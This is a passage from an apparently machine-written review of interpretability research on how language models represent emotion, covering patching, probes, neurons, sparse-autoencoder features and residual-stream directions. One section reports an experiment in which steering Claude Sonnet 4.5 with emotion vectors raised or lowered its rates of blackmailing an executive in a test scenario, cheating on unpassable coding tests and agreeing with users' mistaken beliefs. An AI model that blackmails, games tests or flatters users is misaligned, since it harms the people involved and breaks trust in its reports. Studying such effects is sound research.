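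Patching five layers at a time also makes it harder to tell which layers matter. If layer 10 alone carried the emotion, every window centred on layers 8 to 12 would succeed, because each includes layer 10. Only the windows centred on 9, 10 and 11 worked, and these are exactly the ones that include all three of those layers. That would make sense if several layers had to be replaced together, but success rates rise and fall too gradually to settle the matter. Patching one layer at a time also gave a peak at layer 10, but with less success, and Tak and colleagues note that patches covering only a few layers are less effective in larger models.

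*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of measuring effects in factual recall: patching several adjacent MLP layers at once, and patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. The joint patch typically gave a peak at least 20% higher. A sharp peak from a wide window is therefore partly a product of the method, and it indicates an effect somewhere within the window.

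A more basic limit comes from patching only the last token. Suppose a model infers fear from "came at me with a knife" at the word "knife", in layer 4, and heads in layer 10 carry the result to the end of the prompt. Patching at the last token would then point to layer 10. Tak and colleagues repeated their experiments on the last five tokens and found no localization except at the last one, but those tokens don't cover most of the story. Their results show which layers bring the emotion to the position where the model answers, but the model may have inferred it in earlier layers and at other tokens.

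### Why other studies find different layers

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reached a conflicting conclusion with the same model family. They trained probes on tweets with six emotion labels and found emotion most readable in the early layers. Positive or negative sentiment in film reviews was most readable in the middle layers. At the last token, the best layer for emotion was layer 7 in the 1B model and layer 4 in the 3B and 8B models. When they combined all the tokens' activations, the best layer in the 8B model was layer 0, with an accuracy of 87%.

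A probe at layer 0 works mostly from which words occur, because the model has hardly begun to process the text. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a classifier that used only weighted word counts chose the right one of ten emotions 54.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a probe on the model's best layer. That was layer 11, but accuracy was about the same from layer 8 to layer 17. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested five depths and found the best one halfway through LLaMA 3.2-3B and three-quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. Most of these results favour the middle layers, but together they don't identify a narrow band.

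In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tried to explain why the findings of Tak and Di Palma conflict, and suspected that differences in prompts and datasets were responsible. Di Palma and colleagues gave the model only the tweet, while Tak and colleagues asked for the emotion and included two solved examples. Tak's team had varied the wording and the number of examples without changing the result, but all their prompts called for an emotion as the next word.

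Maheswaran and Desarkar trained probes on five Llama and Gemma models with both kinds of prompt and a plain question without examples. They used tweets, dialogues, stories written by a language model, and crowd-enVENT with and without its emotion words. They also tried a wordier version of the question that matched the length of the prompt with examples. The table shows the percent accuracy of their last-token probes for six emotions at some of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, numbered from 0.

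| Texts and prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, no question | 57 | 57 | 54 | 52 | 54 |
| Tweets, short question | 57 | 63 | 70 | 81 | 79 |
| Tweets, long question | 56 | 58 | 54 | 54 | 56 |
| Tweets, question with examples | 56 | 67 | 73 | 78 | 75 |
| crowd-enVENT, no question | 65 | 69 | 69 | 72 | 72 |
| crowd-enVENT, short question | 60 | 70 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
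| crowd-enVENT, long question | 62 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 72 |
| crowd-enVENT, question with examples | 57 | 75 | 81 | 81 | 80 |

The two sets of findings can both be right. On bare tweets, accuracy peaks by layer 7 and then drops slightly, much as Di Palma and colleagues found. With examples on crowd-enVENT, accuracy rises until about the middle layers and then levels off, as Tak and colleagues found. Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the difference to which information helps predict the next word. If the next word is an emotion, later layers keep and strengthen the emotion information. Otherwise, they may replace it with information more useful for the prediction.

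The long question doesn't fit this explanation. It also asks the model to infer the emotion, yet the accuracies look almost the same as with no question. The same thing happened in Llama 3.2 1B. Maheswaran and Desarkar included the long question to show that a longer prompt doesn't by itself raise accuracy. It does show that, but it also shows that asking for the emotion isn't enough. They don't explain why one wording works and another fails.

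Their most robust positive result concerns later layers. For each emotion, they computed a direction from pairs of texts, one with the emotion and one without, and tested whether the first text of a pair scored higher along it. Directions from the machine-written stories sorted 86% to 97% of crowd-enVENT pairs correctly in Llama 3.1 8B, where guessing would give 50%. Directions from crowd-enVENT did no better, even though they were tested on reshuffled pairs of their training texts. These figures are from the best layer for each emotion, which was between 19 and 31. In early layers, directions from different datasets were less similar, and in Gemma some pointed opposite ways.

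Tak's most specific claim, that particular attention sublayers gather the emotion, did not hold when Maheswaran and Desarkar patched Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two of Tak's ten models, using a prompt modelled on Tak's. Patching attention or MLP outputs rarely transferred the emotion, even over five layers. Only patching the residual stream succeeded often, and mainly in later layers. They concluded that the information is spread over many layers, so they used probes for the rest of the study. The two teams selected different texts and emotions, which might explain some of the difference, but a failure in the same models is still a serious problem for the claim. Tak's broader finding, that emotion becomes available at the last token around the middle layers when the prompt calls for it, is better supported, and *Whether, Not Which* reports similar results with texts that contain no emotion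 keywords.

### Good news and bad news

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) proposes that the location also depends on the emotion. It studies valence, or how positive or negative something is, in Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. It places negative valence in early layers and positive valence in middle to late layers.

Venkatesh uses sets of three prompts: one with good news, one with bad news, and a neutral baseline. In one set, the speaker has just been accepted into a dream PhD programme, been rejected from it, or received an email about it. Venkatesh copies residual-stream activations from the good-news or bad-news run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, and measures a valence score, which compares the logits of words such as "congratulations" and "happy" with those of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Both patches start from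 the same neutral run, so a difference between them can't come from the baseline or the general topic. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is about to write something sad, because most of the words that lower the score are emotionally flat.

An earlier write-up of the project, *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, gives figures for 50 good-news and 50 bad-news pairs. For good news, the layer with the largest effect was on average about 50% of the way through Llama and 45% through Qwen 3B. For bad news, it was at 16% and 22%. The score changed sign between the good and bad versions in 70% of cases in Llama and 84% in Qwen. The later paper also finds an earlier peak for bad news in all three models. This pattern is clear for academic and personal news but less consistent for career news.

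The rule for choosing the "top layer" may have produced this gap. As the paper defines it, the patching effect is the patched score minus the neutral score, and the top layer is the one with the largest effect:

$$l^* = \arg\max_l\,\bigl(s_{\text{patched}}(l) - s_{\text{neutral}}\bigr)$$

This works for good news, which should raise the score. Bad news should lower it, and then the largest value belongs to the layer where patching lowers the score least. Here is an invented 16-layer model that handles both kinds of news in the same layers:

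| Layer patched | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score, good news | +0.1 | +0.4 | +3.3 | +3.1 | +3.0 |
| Change in score, bad news | −0.1 | −0.4 | −3.3 | −3.1 | −3.0 |

The rule picks layer 8 for good news and layer 1 for bad news, although patching layer 1 does almost nothing. Tak and colleagues also found that patching the stream at the last token has no effect in the early layers. Repeating the analysis on more topics or models wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rule would produce the same gap each time.

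Zhang and Nanda avoid this by dividing the patching effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 always means full restoration. In the invented model, that difference is +3.0 for good news and −3.0 for bad news, and layer 8 scores 1.1 for both.

This interpretation relies on the published definition, but the code may have used absolute values. One result suggests that it did. The earlier write-up reports that bad-news prompts with larger maximum patching effects had more negative scores (r = −0.64 in Llama and −0.80 in Qwen), as one would expect if "larger" meant a stronger effect in either direction. But the paper describes its heatmaps as running from negative to positive effects, which fits the signed definition.

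The steering results give little support to separate locations for good and bad news. Adding the good-news direction at the good-news layer made 92% to 100% of neutral prompts more positive, and subtracting it there made 70% to 84% of them more negative. So the middle and late layers can control negative valence too. The direction taken from the bad-news layer had a strongly reversed effect in Llama and a weak effect in the Qwen models.

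In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese found another asymmetry in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Steering towards positive text worked only in layers 12 to 16, while steering towards negative text worked in layers 8 to 20. This is only a pilot, with four prompts, and it suggests that negative valence has a wider range of layers, not an earlier location. Someone could settle the question for Venkatesh's models by recomputing the top layers from the existing patching results with Zhang and Nanda's measure.

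## The case for selective neurons and learned sparse features

Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so knowing which layers matter still leaves thousands of candidates. Some researchers narrow the search to units that are selective for one emotion, meaning units that are active, or change the model's answer, mainly when that emotion is involved. They disagree about whether these units should be the model's own neurons or the features that an SAE learns.

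### Neurons that are active for one emotion

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, searched the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 for emotion neurons. Real conversations often mix emotions, so they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write short dialogues that each convey only one, with ten dialogues for each of six emotions on each of 5,040 topics. Three models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, then labelled every dialogue, and the researchers kept the 293,715 for which at least two labels matched the intended emotion. They set aside 5% of these for testing.

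For each neuron $u$, they measured the share of tokens on which it was active (above zero) in dialogues with emotion $e$. They divided this share, $P_{u,e}$, by its sum over all six emotions and calculated the entropy of the result:

$$\hat{P}_{u,e} = \frac{P_{u,e}}{\sum_{e'} P_{u,e'}}, \qquad H_u = -\sum_e \hat{P}_{u,e} \log \hat{P}_{u,e}$$

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active for only one emotion, and log 6, or about 1.79, for one that is equally active for all six. The emotion neurons are the 1% with the lowest entropy. Here is how the rule treats three invented neurons:

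| | Neuron F | Neuron G | Neuron H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on angry tokens | 30% | 0.3% | 60% |
| Active on tokens of each other emotion | 2% | 0.02% | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.75 |
| Lead of anger over the next emotion, in percentage points | 28 | 0.28 | 30 |

F and G get the same entropy, although F is active a hundred times as often and probably matters much more. H ranks far below both, even though it has the largest lead. The rule also uses only how often a neuron is active, not how strongly it activates or what it writes to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues' ranking does use what a neuron writes, but it doesn't compare the neuron's activation across emotions.

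In the 8B model, anger had the most neurons (1,882) and surprise the fewest (1,070). The six counts add up to 9,069, about twice the number of selected neurons (1% of the model's 458,752), so the average selected neuron is counted for about two emotions. Anger and disgust overlapped most, at about 48%, while happiness shared only 4% to 8% of its neurons with either. Many of these neurons are therefore selective for a small group of emotions rather than just one.

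### Uneven effects of masking

Lee and colleagues then masked (ablated) each emotion's neurons and asked the model to name the emotion in the test dialogues. Masking the disgust neurons of the 8B model cut its accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. But masking the happiness neurons hardly changed its accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly raised its accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, the large drop was in accuracy on surprise, which fell from 93.17% to 73.83%, while accuracy on disgust barely changed.

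They also varied the proportion of neurons masked in the 70B model from 1% to 5%. Accuracy on anger fell by about 2 points at 1% and by 4 to 5 points at higher proportions. Accuracy on surprise fell by over 20 points at 1% and by another point or two after that. For disgust, masking more neurons produced small changes in both directions.

Masking different layers also had uneven effects. Masking surprise neurons lowered accuracy by 4.15 points in the bottom layers, 10.46 in the middle layers and 20.75 in all layers together, which suggests that the model relies on surprise neurons at several depths. Masking only the top layers lowered accuracy on disgust by 1.63 points, but masking every layer hardly lowered it. This may be because masking the bottom layers sometimes raised accuracy on disgust, offsetting the loss.

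The large drops after masking are good evidence that some of the selected neurons matter for some emotions. Where masking caused no such drop, Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons take over, and they warn against concluding that the model has no neurons for those emotions. Other neurons may take over, but if a drop confirms that emotion neurons exist and the lack of one indicates compensation, no masking result can count against their existence. The selection rule might also have picked neurons with little influence on the answer.

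### Masking that raises accuracy

In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng and colleagues encountered the same problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, using everyday dialogues for the six emotions and other datasets for metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm. The table shows the change in accuracy on each emotion, in percentage points, for three ways of masking that emotion's neurons.

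| | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +5.46 | +4.32 | +7.92 | +1.22 | −2.85 | +3.47 |
| Mean | +6.79 | −1.13 | +5.84 | +5.37 | −3.59 | +5.62 |
| Adaptive | −9.25 | −8.63 | −10.14 | −7.85 | −11.42 | −14.26 |

When Zheng and colleagues zeroed the neurons, accuracy rose for five of the six emotions. Accuracy for disgust rose by 3 points, whereas it had fallen by 59 points when Lee and colleagues tested the same model. Lee and colleagues found their neurons concentrated in the middle layers of the 8B model, while Zheng and colleagues found few before layer 25 and most near the top.

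Zheng and colleagues suggest that removing neurons outright makes other pathways more dominant, and that mean masking leaves enough information for the model to infer the answer. The second explanation is doubtful because they replaced the masked neuron's activation with the average of the other neurons in the same layer, rather than the neuron's own average, so the new value keeps nothing of what that neuron normally does.

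The paper's entropy formula may be part of the problem. As printed, it uses $P_{u,e}$ directly, without dividing by the sum over emotions. Without that step, the entropy is lowest for neurons that are almost never or almost always active, whether or not they are selective. Neuron F in the table above would score 0.75 and neuron G only 0.03. A neuron active on 0.02% of tokens for every emotion would score 0.01 and rank ahead of both. Masking neurons like these would reveal little about emotion. The code may include the missing step, since the paper describes the entropy as measuring how concentrated the distribution is.

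Their solution is adaptive masking. They calculate how much each neuron's average activation differs between texts with the target emotion and other texts, and choose the 10% with the largest differences. They then reduce these neurons' activations without removing them entirely. If accuracy on a development set hasn't fallen, they raise the strength of the masking and the threshold for choosing neurons, and try again.

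With this method, accuracy fell for every emotion on the test set, and by 6 to 12 points on a second dialogue dataset. Zheng and colleagues take this as a reliable causal test, but the procedure strengthens the masking whenever accuracy fails to fall, so a fall is close to guaranteed. The test set results show that the damage carries over to new texts, but not that these neurons matter more than others. To show that, the researchers would have to run the same procedure on randomly chosen neurons and see whether it took much stronger masking to do the same damage. The method also replaces the entropy rule with a different way of choosing neurons, so the improvement over zero masking may have little to do with masking more gently.

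Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared selection rules more directly by zeroing 0.5% of the neurons in three models that take speech as input. Zeroing neurons chosen by entropy changed accuracy on their own emotion by only about a point in two of the models. Choosing neurons by how far their activation rate for one emotion differs from their average rate lowered accuracy on that emotion by 13 to 15 points and on the others by at most 2. Choosing them by how far their rate for one emotion exceeds their rate for the next-highest emotion worked about as well. Choosing the most frequently active neurons did not isolate individual emotions, and in one model it lowered accuracy on every emotion by about 35 points. Zeroing random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point or less. The two successful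 rules use differences between activation rates, so they favour neurons that are active often enough to matter, such as F and H. That would explain their advantage over entropy, and it suggests that some of the weak results in text models come from the selection rule.

### Why some researchers prefer learned features

A neuron that is active mainly for anger in a set of emotional dialogues may also be active for tax forms or computer code, which the set doesn't contain. Anthropic (2023) argued more generally against using neurons as units of analysis for this reason. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Intervening on a neuron that responds to both emotional and unrelated content can have side effects that have nothing to do with emotion.

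An SAE is supposed to separate the mixture. To encode an activation, it takes the dot product of the stream with each feature's encoder vector, adds a bias, and sets the result to zero if it is below a threshold. The threshold is zero in some SAEs and learned for each feature in others. For the stream $(4, 2, 3)$ from the earlier example, an anger feature with encoder vector $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and bias −1 would give a dot product of 4 and a result of 3. A feature for formal letters, with encoder vector $(0, 0, 1)$ and bias −2.5, would give a result of 0.5. If both thresholds are 1, the anger feature has an activation of 3 and the letter feature has an activation of 0.

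If the anger feature's decoder vector is also $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, ablating the feature removes $(1.8, 2.4, 0)$ from the stream and leaves the third coordinate unchanged. Zeroing neuron A in the earlier example removed $(2, 2, -2)$, which also changed the third coordinate, even though that coordinate is unrelated to anger. A well-learned feature therefore allows a more precise intervention. However, a feature of the residual stream describes the running total and doesn't identify the heads or neurons that produced it, which is a disadvantage for localization.

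### Selecting features by their effects

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, used SAEs to study emotion recognition in seven models (six from Google's Gemma family, plus Llama 3.1 8B). They used public SAEs for the residual stream at every layer, with about 16,000 features per layer for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama. For four of the Gemma models they used two SAEs that differ in sparsity, giving eleven settings. They combined four datasets into 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled their own emotion, and asked the models to choose among anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust.

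They encoded the stream at the last token of each prompt and first filtered the features by activation. They removed features active on fewer than 1% of the texts and, for each emotion, kept the 10% with the highest average activation on texts with that label. This filter only finds features that accompany an emotion, including many that are strongly active on any text.

Next, they zeroed the remaining features one at a time and recorded how the logit of each emotion's name changed. If $w_e$ is the change for emotion $e$, they calculated

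$$p_e = \frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'} |w_{e'}|}$$

and then the entropy of these six values, scaled so that its maximum is 1. A feature that shifts the fear logit by 0.9 and each of the others by 0.02 has $p_{\text{fear}} = 0.9$ and a low entropy. One that shifts all six by the same amount has an entropy of 1, even if it has a large effect. The researchers fitted a statistical model that sorted the features into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, and kept the low-entropy one.

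Lee and colleagues applied entropy to how often a neuron is active, while Shu and colleagues apply it to the effects of removing a feature. Those effects are a much better basis for a claim about function. Shu and colleagues' measure also excludes features that merely raise the scores of all the emotion words together.

The effects of individual features can overlap, so the researchers tested features together to avoid keeping more than necessary. They ranked the selective features in each layer by individual effect, jointly ablated the top 1 to 30, and kept the smallest set at which the joint effect levelled off. This left an average of 251 features per model, or 3.3 per layer for each emotion. In Gemma-2-9B, the 264 selected features are about 0.04% of the 688,128 available.

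That number depends on the SAE as well as the model. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B, the method found 518 features with one SAE and 161 with the other. The emotions also differed a great deal, as these averages over the eleven settings show:

| | Selected features | Average effect of one feature on the emotion's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 |
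| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 |

Fear and surprise have a small number of features with strong effects, while disgust has many with weak effects. The counts for each emotion add up to about 291, only 40 more than the number of distinct features, so most features belong to a single emotion. Anger and disgust share the most features, just as they shared the most neurons in Lee and colleagues' work.

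Some features respond to only part of an emotion category. When Shu and colleagues grouped texts by which disgust features they activated in Gemma-2-2B, one group was mostly about spoiled food and bad table manners, and another was mostly about cruelty, obscenity and other offensive behaviour. Joy texts sometimes split into those about shared experiences and those about achievements. A search for one unit per emotion could miss these distinctions.

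### How much the answers depend on the features

To test whether an emotion's selected features were necessary, Shu and colleagues zeroed all of them in one layer and counted how many correct answers changed to another emotion. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing them in the earliest layers with emotion features changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, but zeroing them in the last layers could change around 80%. Patching features from a text with one emotion into a text with another also worked better in later layers.

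The increase is partly expected, because the researchers selected features by their effect on the logit of a word such as "fear", and a feature in one of the last layers can raise that logit directly. The model also has fewer layers left in which to compensate for the loss of a late feature. The late features clearly influence the answer, but they may contribute more to expressing it than to computing it.

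Fear was the easiest emotion to remove and to induce, which fits its small number of strong features. Surprise has nearly as few features, and their effects are equally strong, but ablating them changed fewer answers than ablating those of any other emotion except disgust. Disgust was also the hardest to induce, and patching in its features often made the model answer "anger".

Amplification gave similarly mixed results. Multiplying the disgust features of one late layer by 8 raised the average F1 score for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and changed little for most other emotions. Amplifying surprise features made recognition worse for almost every emotion. These features are weakly active on many texts that express other emotions, so a large enough multiplier makes the model choose "surprise" over the right answer.

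Shu and colleagues therefore trained a separate multiplier for each selected feature, using 400 labelled texts per emotion. This raised the average F1 score across the six emotions from 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.66 for adding solved examples to the prompt. It is impressive that training about 251 numbers achieved this gain without changing scores on four general benchmarks. Training multipliers for the same number of other features would show how much of the gain depends on the choice of features.

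### Restoring features downstream

Shu and colleagues also tested whether the features in one layer affect those in the next layer that has any selected for the same emotion. Call the upstream set $X$ and the downstream set $M$. They zeroed $X$, let the model run on, and then repeated the run with $X$ still at zero but $M$ put back to its activations from the normal run. Shu and colleagues compare the emotion's logit in three runs: the normal one, the one with $X$ zeroed, and the one with $M$ restored as well. The recovery ratio is the share of the loss that the restoration makes good:

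$$R = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{zeroed}}}{s_{\text{normal}} - s_{\text{zeroed}}}$$

Suppose the fear logit is normally 12.0 and falls to 10.5 when the fear features in layer 20 are zeroed. The fear features in layer 22 also become less active. Restoring the layer 22 features to their normal activations, while keeping the layer 20 features at zero, raises the logit to 11.7. The ablation lowered the logit by 1.5 and the restoration recovered 1.2 of that, so $R$ is 80%.

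This is evidence of a path from $X$ through $M$ to the answer. Restoring $M$ after zeroing the upstream features $X$ can recover the effect only if $X$ affects $M$ and $M$ affects the logit. Average recovery in the seven models ranged from 73% to 105% for fear and from 51% to 75% for disgust. A larger share of the disgust features' effect must therefore reach the answer by other routes, possibly through features that the selection missed.

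A ratio above 100% is possible because zeroing $X$ can also trigger changes elsewhere that raise the fear logit. Restoring $M$ then adds the original signal to the effect of those changes.

The path may be very simple, however. All these features belong to the residual stream, which carries everything written to it on to later layers. If the SAEs for layers 20 and 22 both have a feature for roughly the same fear direction, zeroing the first removes a vector from the stream and restoring the second puts it back. Recovery would be high even if the heads and MLPs in between did nothing with fear. To test this, one could zero $X$ again while holding the outputs of those heads and MLPs at their normal values. If $M$ falls just as far, the stream is merely passing the vector along, but if it falls less, the components in between were responding to $X$ and helping to produce $M$.

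### The case for going back to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that researchers need learned features to find small sets of important units. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form when the other MLP neurons were set to their average activations, and lost nearly all of it without those 200. Sets of SAE features with the same performance were no smaller.

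Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured SAEs. First, those comparisons used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP writes to the residual stream, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Second, the usual way of estimating each unit's importance from gradients was noisy, and a better method closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs. They add that working with neurons avoids the extra training and reconstruction error of an SAE.

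Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October 2026 and argued that most neurons have one understandable meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours, which fox faces and some flames also have. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, were interpretable, compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata could interpret in 2023. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, the earlier and later figures measure different things, so the improvement is smaller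 than it looks.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee understanding all of it.

These results weaken the argument that neurons are too mixed to study, but they don't establish that emotion neurons exist. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons could form a small set for subject-verb agreement even if all of them also had other functions. Agreement is also a choice between two forms with a clear grammatical rule, whereas inferring emotion from an account of a family quarrel depends on much vaguer evidence.

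How much a model depends on a learned feature can vary with the family of SAEs the feature comes from. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, which studied features that respond to a single word, where it is easy to check what a feature stands for. After Llama Scope features were ablated, the word returned to within twice its original rank in 96% to 98% of cases. Gemma Scope features were harder to replace. Shu and colleagues used Llama Scope for Llama and Gemma Scope for the Gemma models, so differences between Llama and Gemma in the emotion results could come from the SAEs.

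*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) offers a middle option between single neurons and SAE features by building each feature from a small group of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the output better than SAE features did, and each can still be traced to particular neurons.

The emotion studies don't show whether neurons or sparse features are the better unit, because the studies also differ in how they selected them. Shu and colleagues' features have more consistent effects than Lee and colleagues' neurons, but Shu and colleagues selected features by ablation, while Lee and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone. A fair comparison would apply Shu and colleagues' whole procedure to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 9,870 texts.

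## The case that emotion is a direction spread across components

The search for emotion neurons and features assumes that some parts of a model matter far more than the rest. Other researchers study directions in the residual stream. Every component adds its output to this stream, so any number of heads and neurons can shift it along an anger direction, and any number of later ones can respond. If many components share this work, no small set of them stands out, and the direction is more useful to study. Several such directions span a subspace, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

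Reichman and colleagues argue this outright, describing emotion as distributed "broadly and redundantly throughout the network". Sofroniew and colleagues also work with directions but take no position on how many components produce them.

### A subspace from rewritten sentences

Reichman and colleagues used a dataset in which neutral sentences also appear in several emotional versions. They ran each version through a model, averaged the activations over its tokens to get one vector, and subtracted the mean of all these vectors. They stacked the results as the rows of a matrix $X$ and computed its singular value decomposition:

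$$X = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in activation space. The sentences vary most along the first, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. $S$ holds the amount of variation along each direction, and $U$ gives each sentence's relative position along it. Because the versions differ mainly in emotion, the first few directions should mostly reflect emotion. They will also reflect anything else that differs systematically between versions, such as length or exclamation marks.

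In Llama 3.1 8B, the first direction runs from anger and fear at one end to happiness, surprise and excitement at the other, much like valence. Reichman and colleagues interpret the next three as a sense of control, approach versus avoidance, and arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is). These labels are loose. For example, fear lies opposite happiness and surprise on both of the first two directions.

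When the emotions were ranked along each direction, the rankings from different layers had an average correlation of 0.87 for the first direction, 0.83 for the second and 0.80 for the third. The emotions keep a similar order across layers, although the directions themselves may change. Some of this stability is expected because each layer passes on the output of earlier layers.

They then tested eight datasets of human writing in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French, ranging from tweets to eighteenth-century plays. For each emotion, they compared the average activation in the new dataset with the average in the rewritten sentences. In five versions of Llama, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the average cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.94, about as high in other languages as in English. The main results don't include the similarity between different emotions, such as anger in tweets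 and happiness in the rewritten sentences. If that similarity is also high, much of the agreement comes from something all the texts share. Linear classifiers working within the subspace identified the emotion in 39% to 47% of the human-written texts, which is above chance but far from reliable.

Distances between texts carried over less well. In Llama and Ministral, they were on average within about 25% of those in the rewritten sentences. In the base version of OLMo 2, they were 35% to 46% too large, and in the instruction-tuned version, they were severely distorted in about half the layers. Reichman and colleagues therefore limit their claim to how the directions are organized.

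Their evidence against a short list of components comes from single neurons. For each neuron, they took its highest activation on each text and tested how well this separated one emotion from the others. The score is the probability that a random text with the emotion activates the neuron more than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the average layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 75% of neurons scored above 0.9 for a basic emotion, with 98% for sadness and 48% for fear.

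Such widespread selectivity doesn't show that the neurons contribute to the model's answer. A neuron computes its activation from the whole residual stream, so if a single head wrote a strong sadness vector, most neurons in later layers would shift a little in response, and many might pass the test for that reason alone. A neuron's highest activation also tends to rise with the length of a text, so a difference in length between sad texts and others could make many neurons pass.

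Reichman and colleagues also trained a small network to shift activations within the subspace's first 40 directions so that the model would name a chosen emotion when asked. In Llama, the model named that emotion for 83% of English texts, up from 9%, and results were similar in other languages and models. Shifting activations within the subspace is clearly an effective way to control the answer, but the model may never make the trained shift on its own.

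### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues covered far more emotions and used simpler arithmetic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics and told it not to use the word or a direct synonym. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged the results over the emotion's 1,200 stories. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the mean over all emotions to get a raw vector for that emotion.

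The raw vectors also picked up things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions of variation there, enough to explain half the variance. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector:

$$v_e = (I - PP^\top)(m_e - \bar{m})$$

Here $m_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, $\bar{m}$ is the mean over all emotions, and the columns of $P$ are the directions from the neutral dialogues.

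The vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions, and their arrangement stays much the same from the early-middle to the late layers. The axis along which they vary most accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second axis accounts for 15% and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

Steering with these vectors had large effects on behaviour. Without steering, the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs of one scenario. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the stream's typical length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Subtracting "calm" raised the rate to 66%. The researchers also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. With steering at twice the earlier strength, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted "desperate" and about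 70% when they added it. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more inclined to go along with users' mistaken beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher.

Adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both made blackmail less common, so neither a general disturbance nor a general shift towards negative emotion would explain the results. The experiment on preferences gives stronger evidence that the model uses these directions when nobody is steering it. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated strongly with how well its ordinary activation predicted the model's preferences (r = 0.85). This holds whatever the vectors represent, which researchers dispute.

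Sofroniew and colleagues did not trace any of these effects to particular heads, neurons or SAE features. They came closest when they compared layers. The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted preferences about equally well in all the layers they tried, but adding them changed preferences strongly only in the middle layers. They conjecture that attention heads there read the emotion on each option and attend to the preferred one, in which case those heads would be a localized set of components. They also looked for a direction that carries a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation and didn't find one. The model may instead use its attention heads to retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

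### Similar geometry at different depths

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, a model with no assistant training, using 205,200 new stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the original design. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller instruction-tuned models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. Each model wrote a full set of stories, and the researchers ran both models on both sets.

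| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal | Where the valence axis is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Reported about two-thirds of the way through |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | Stable across depth |
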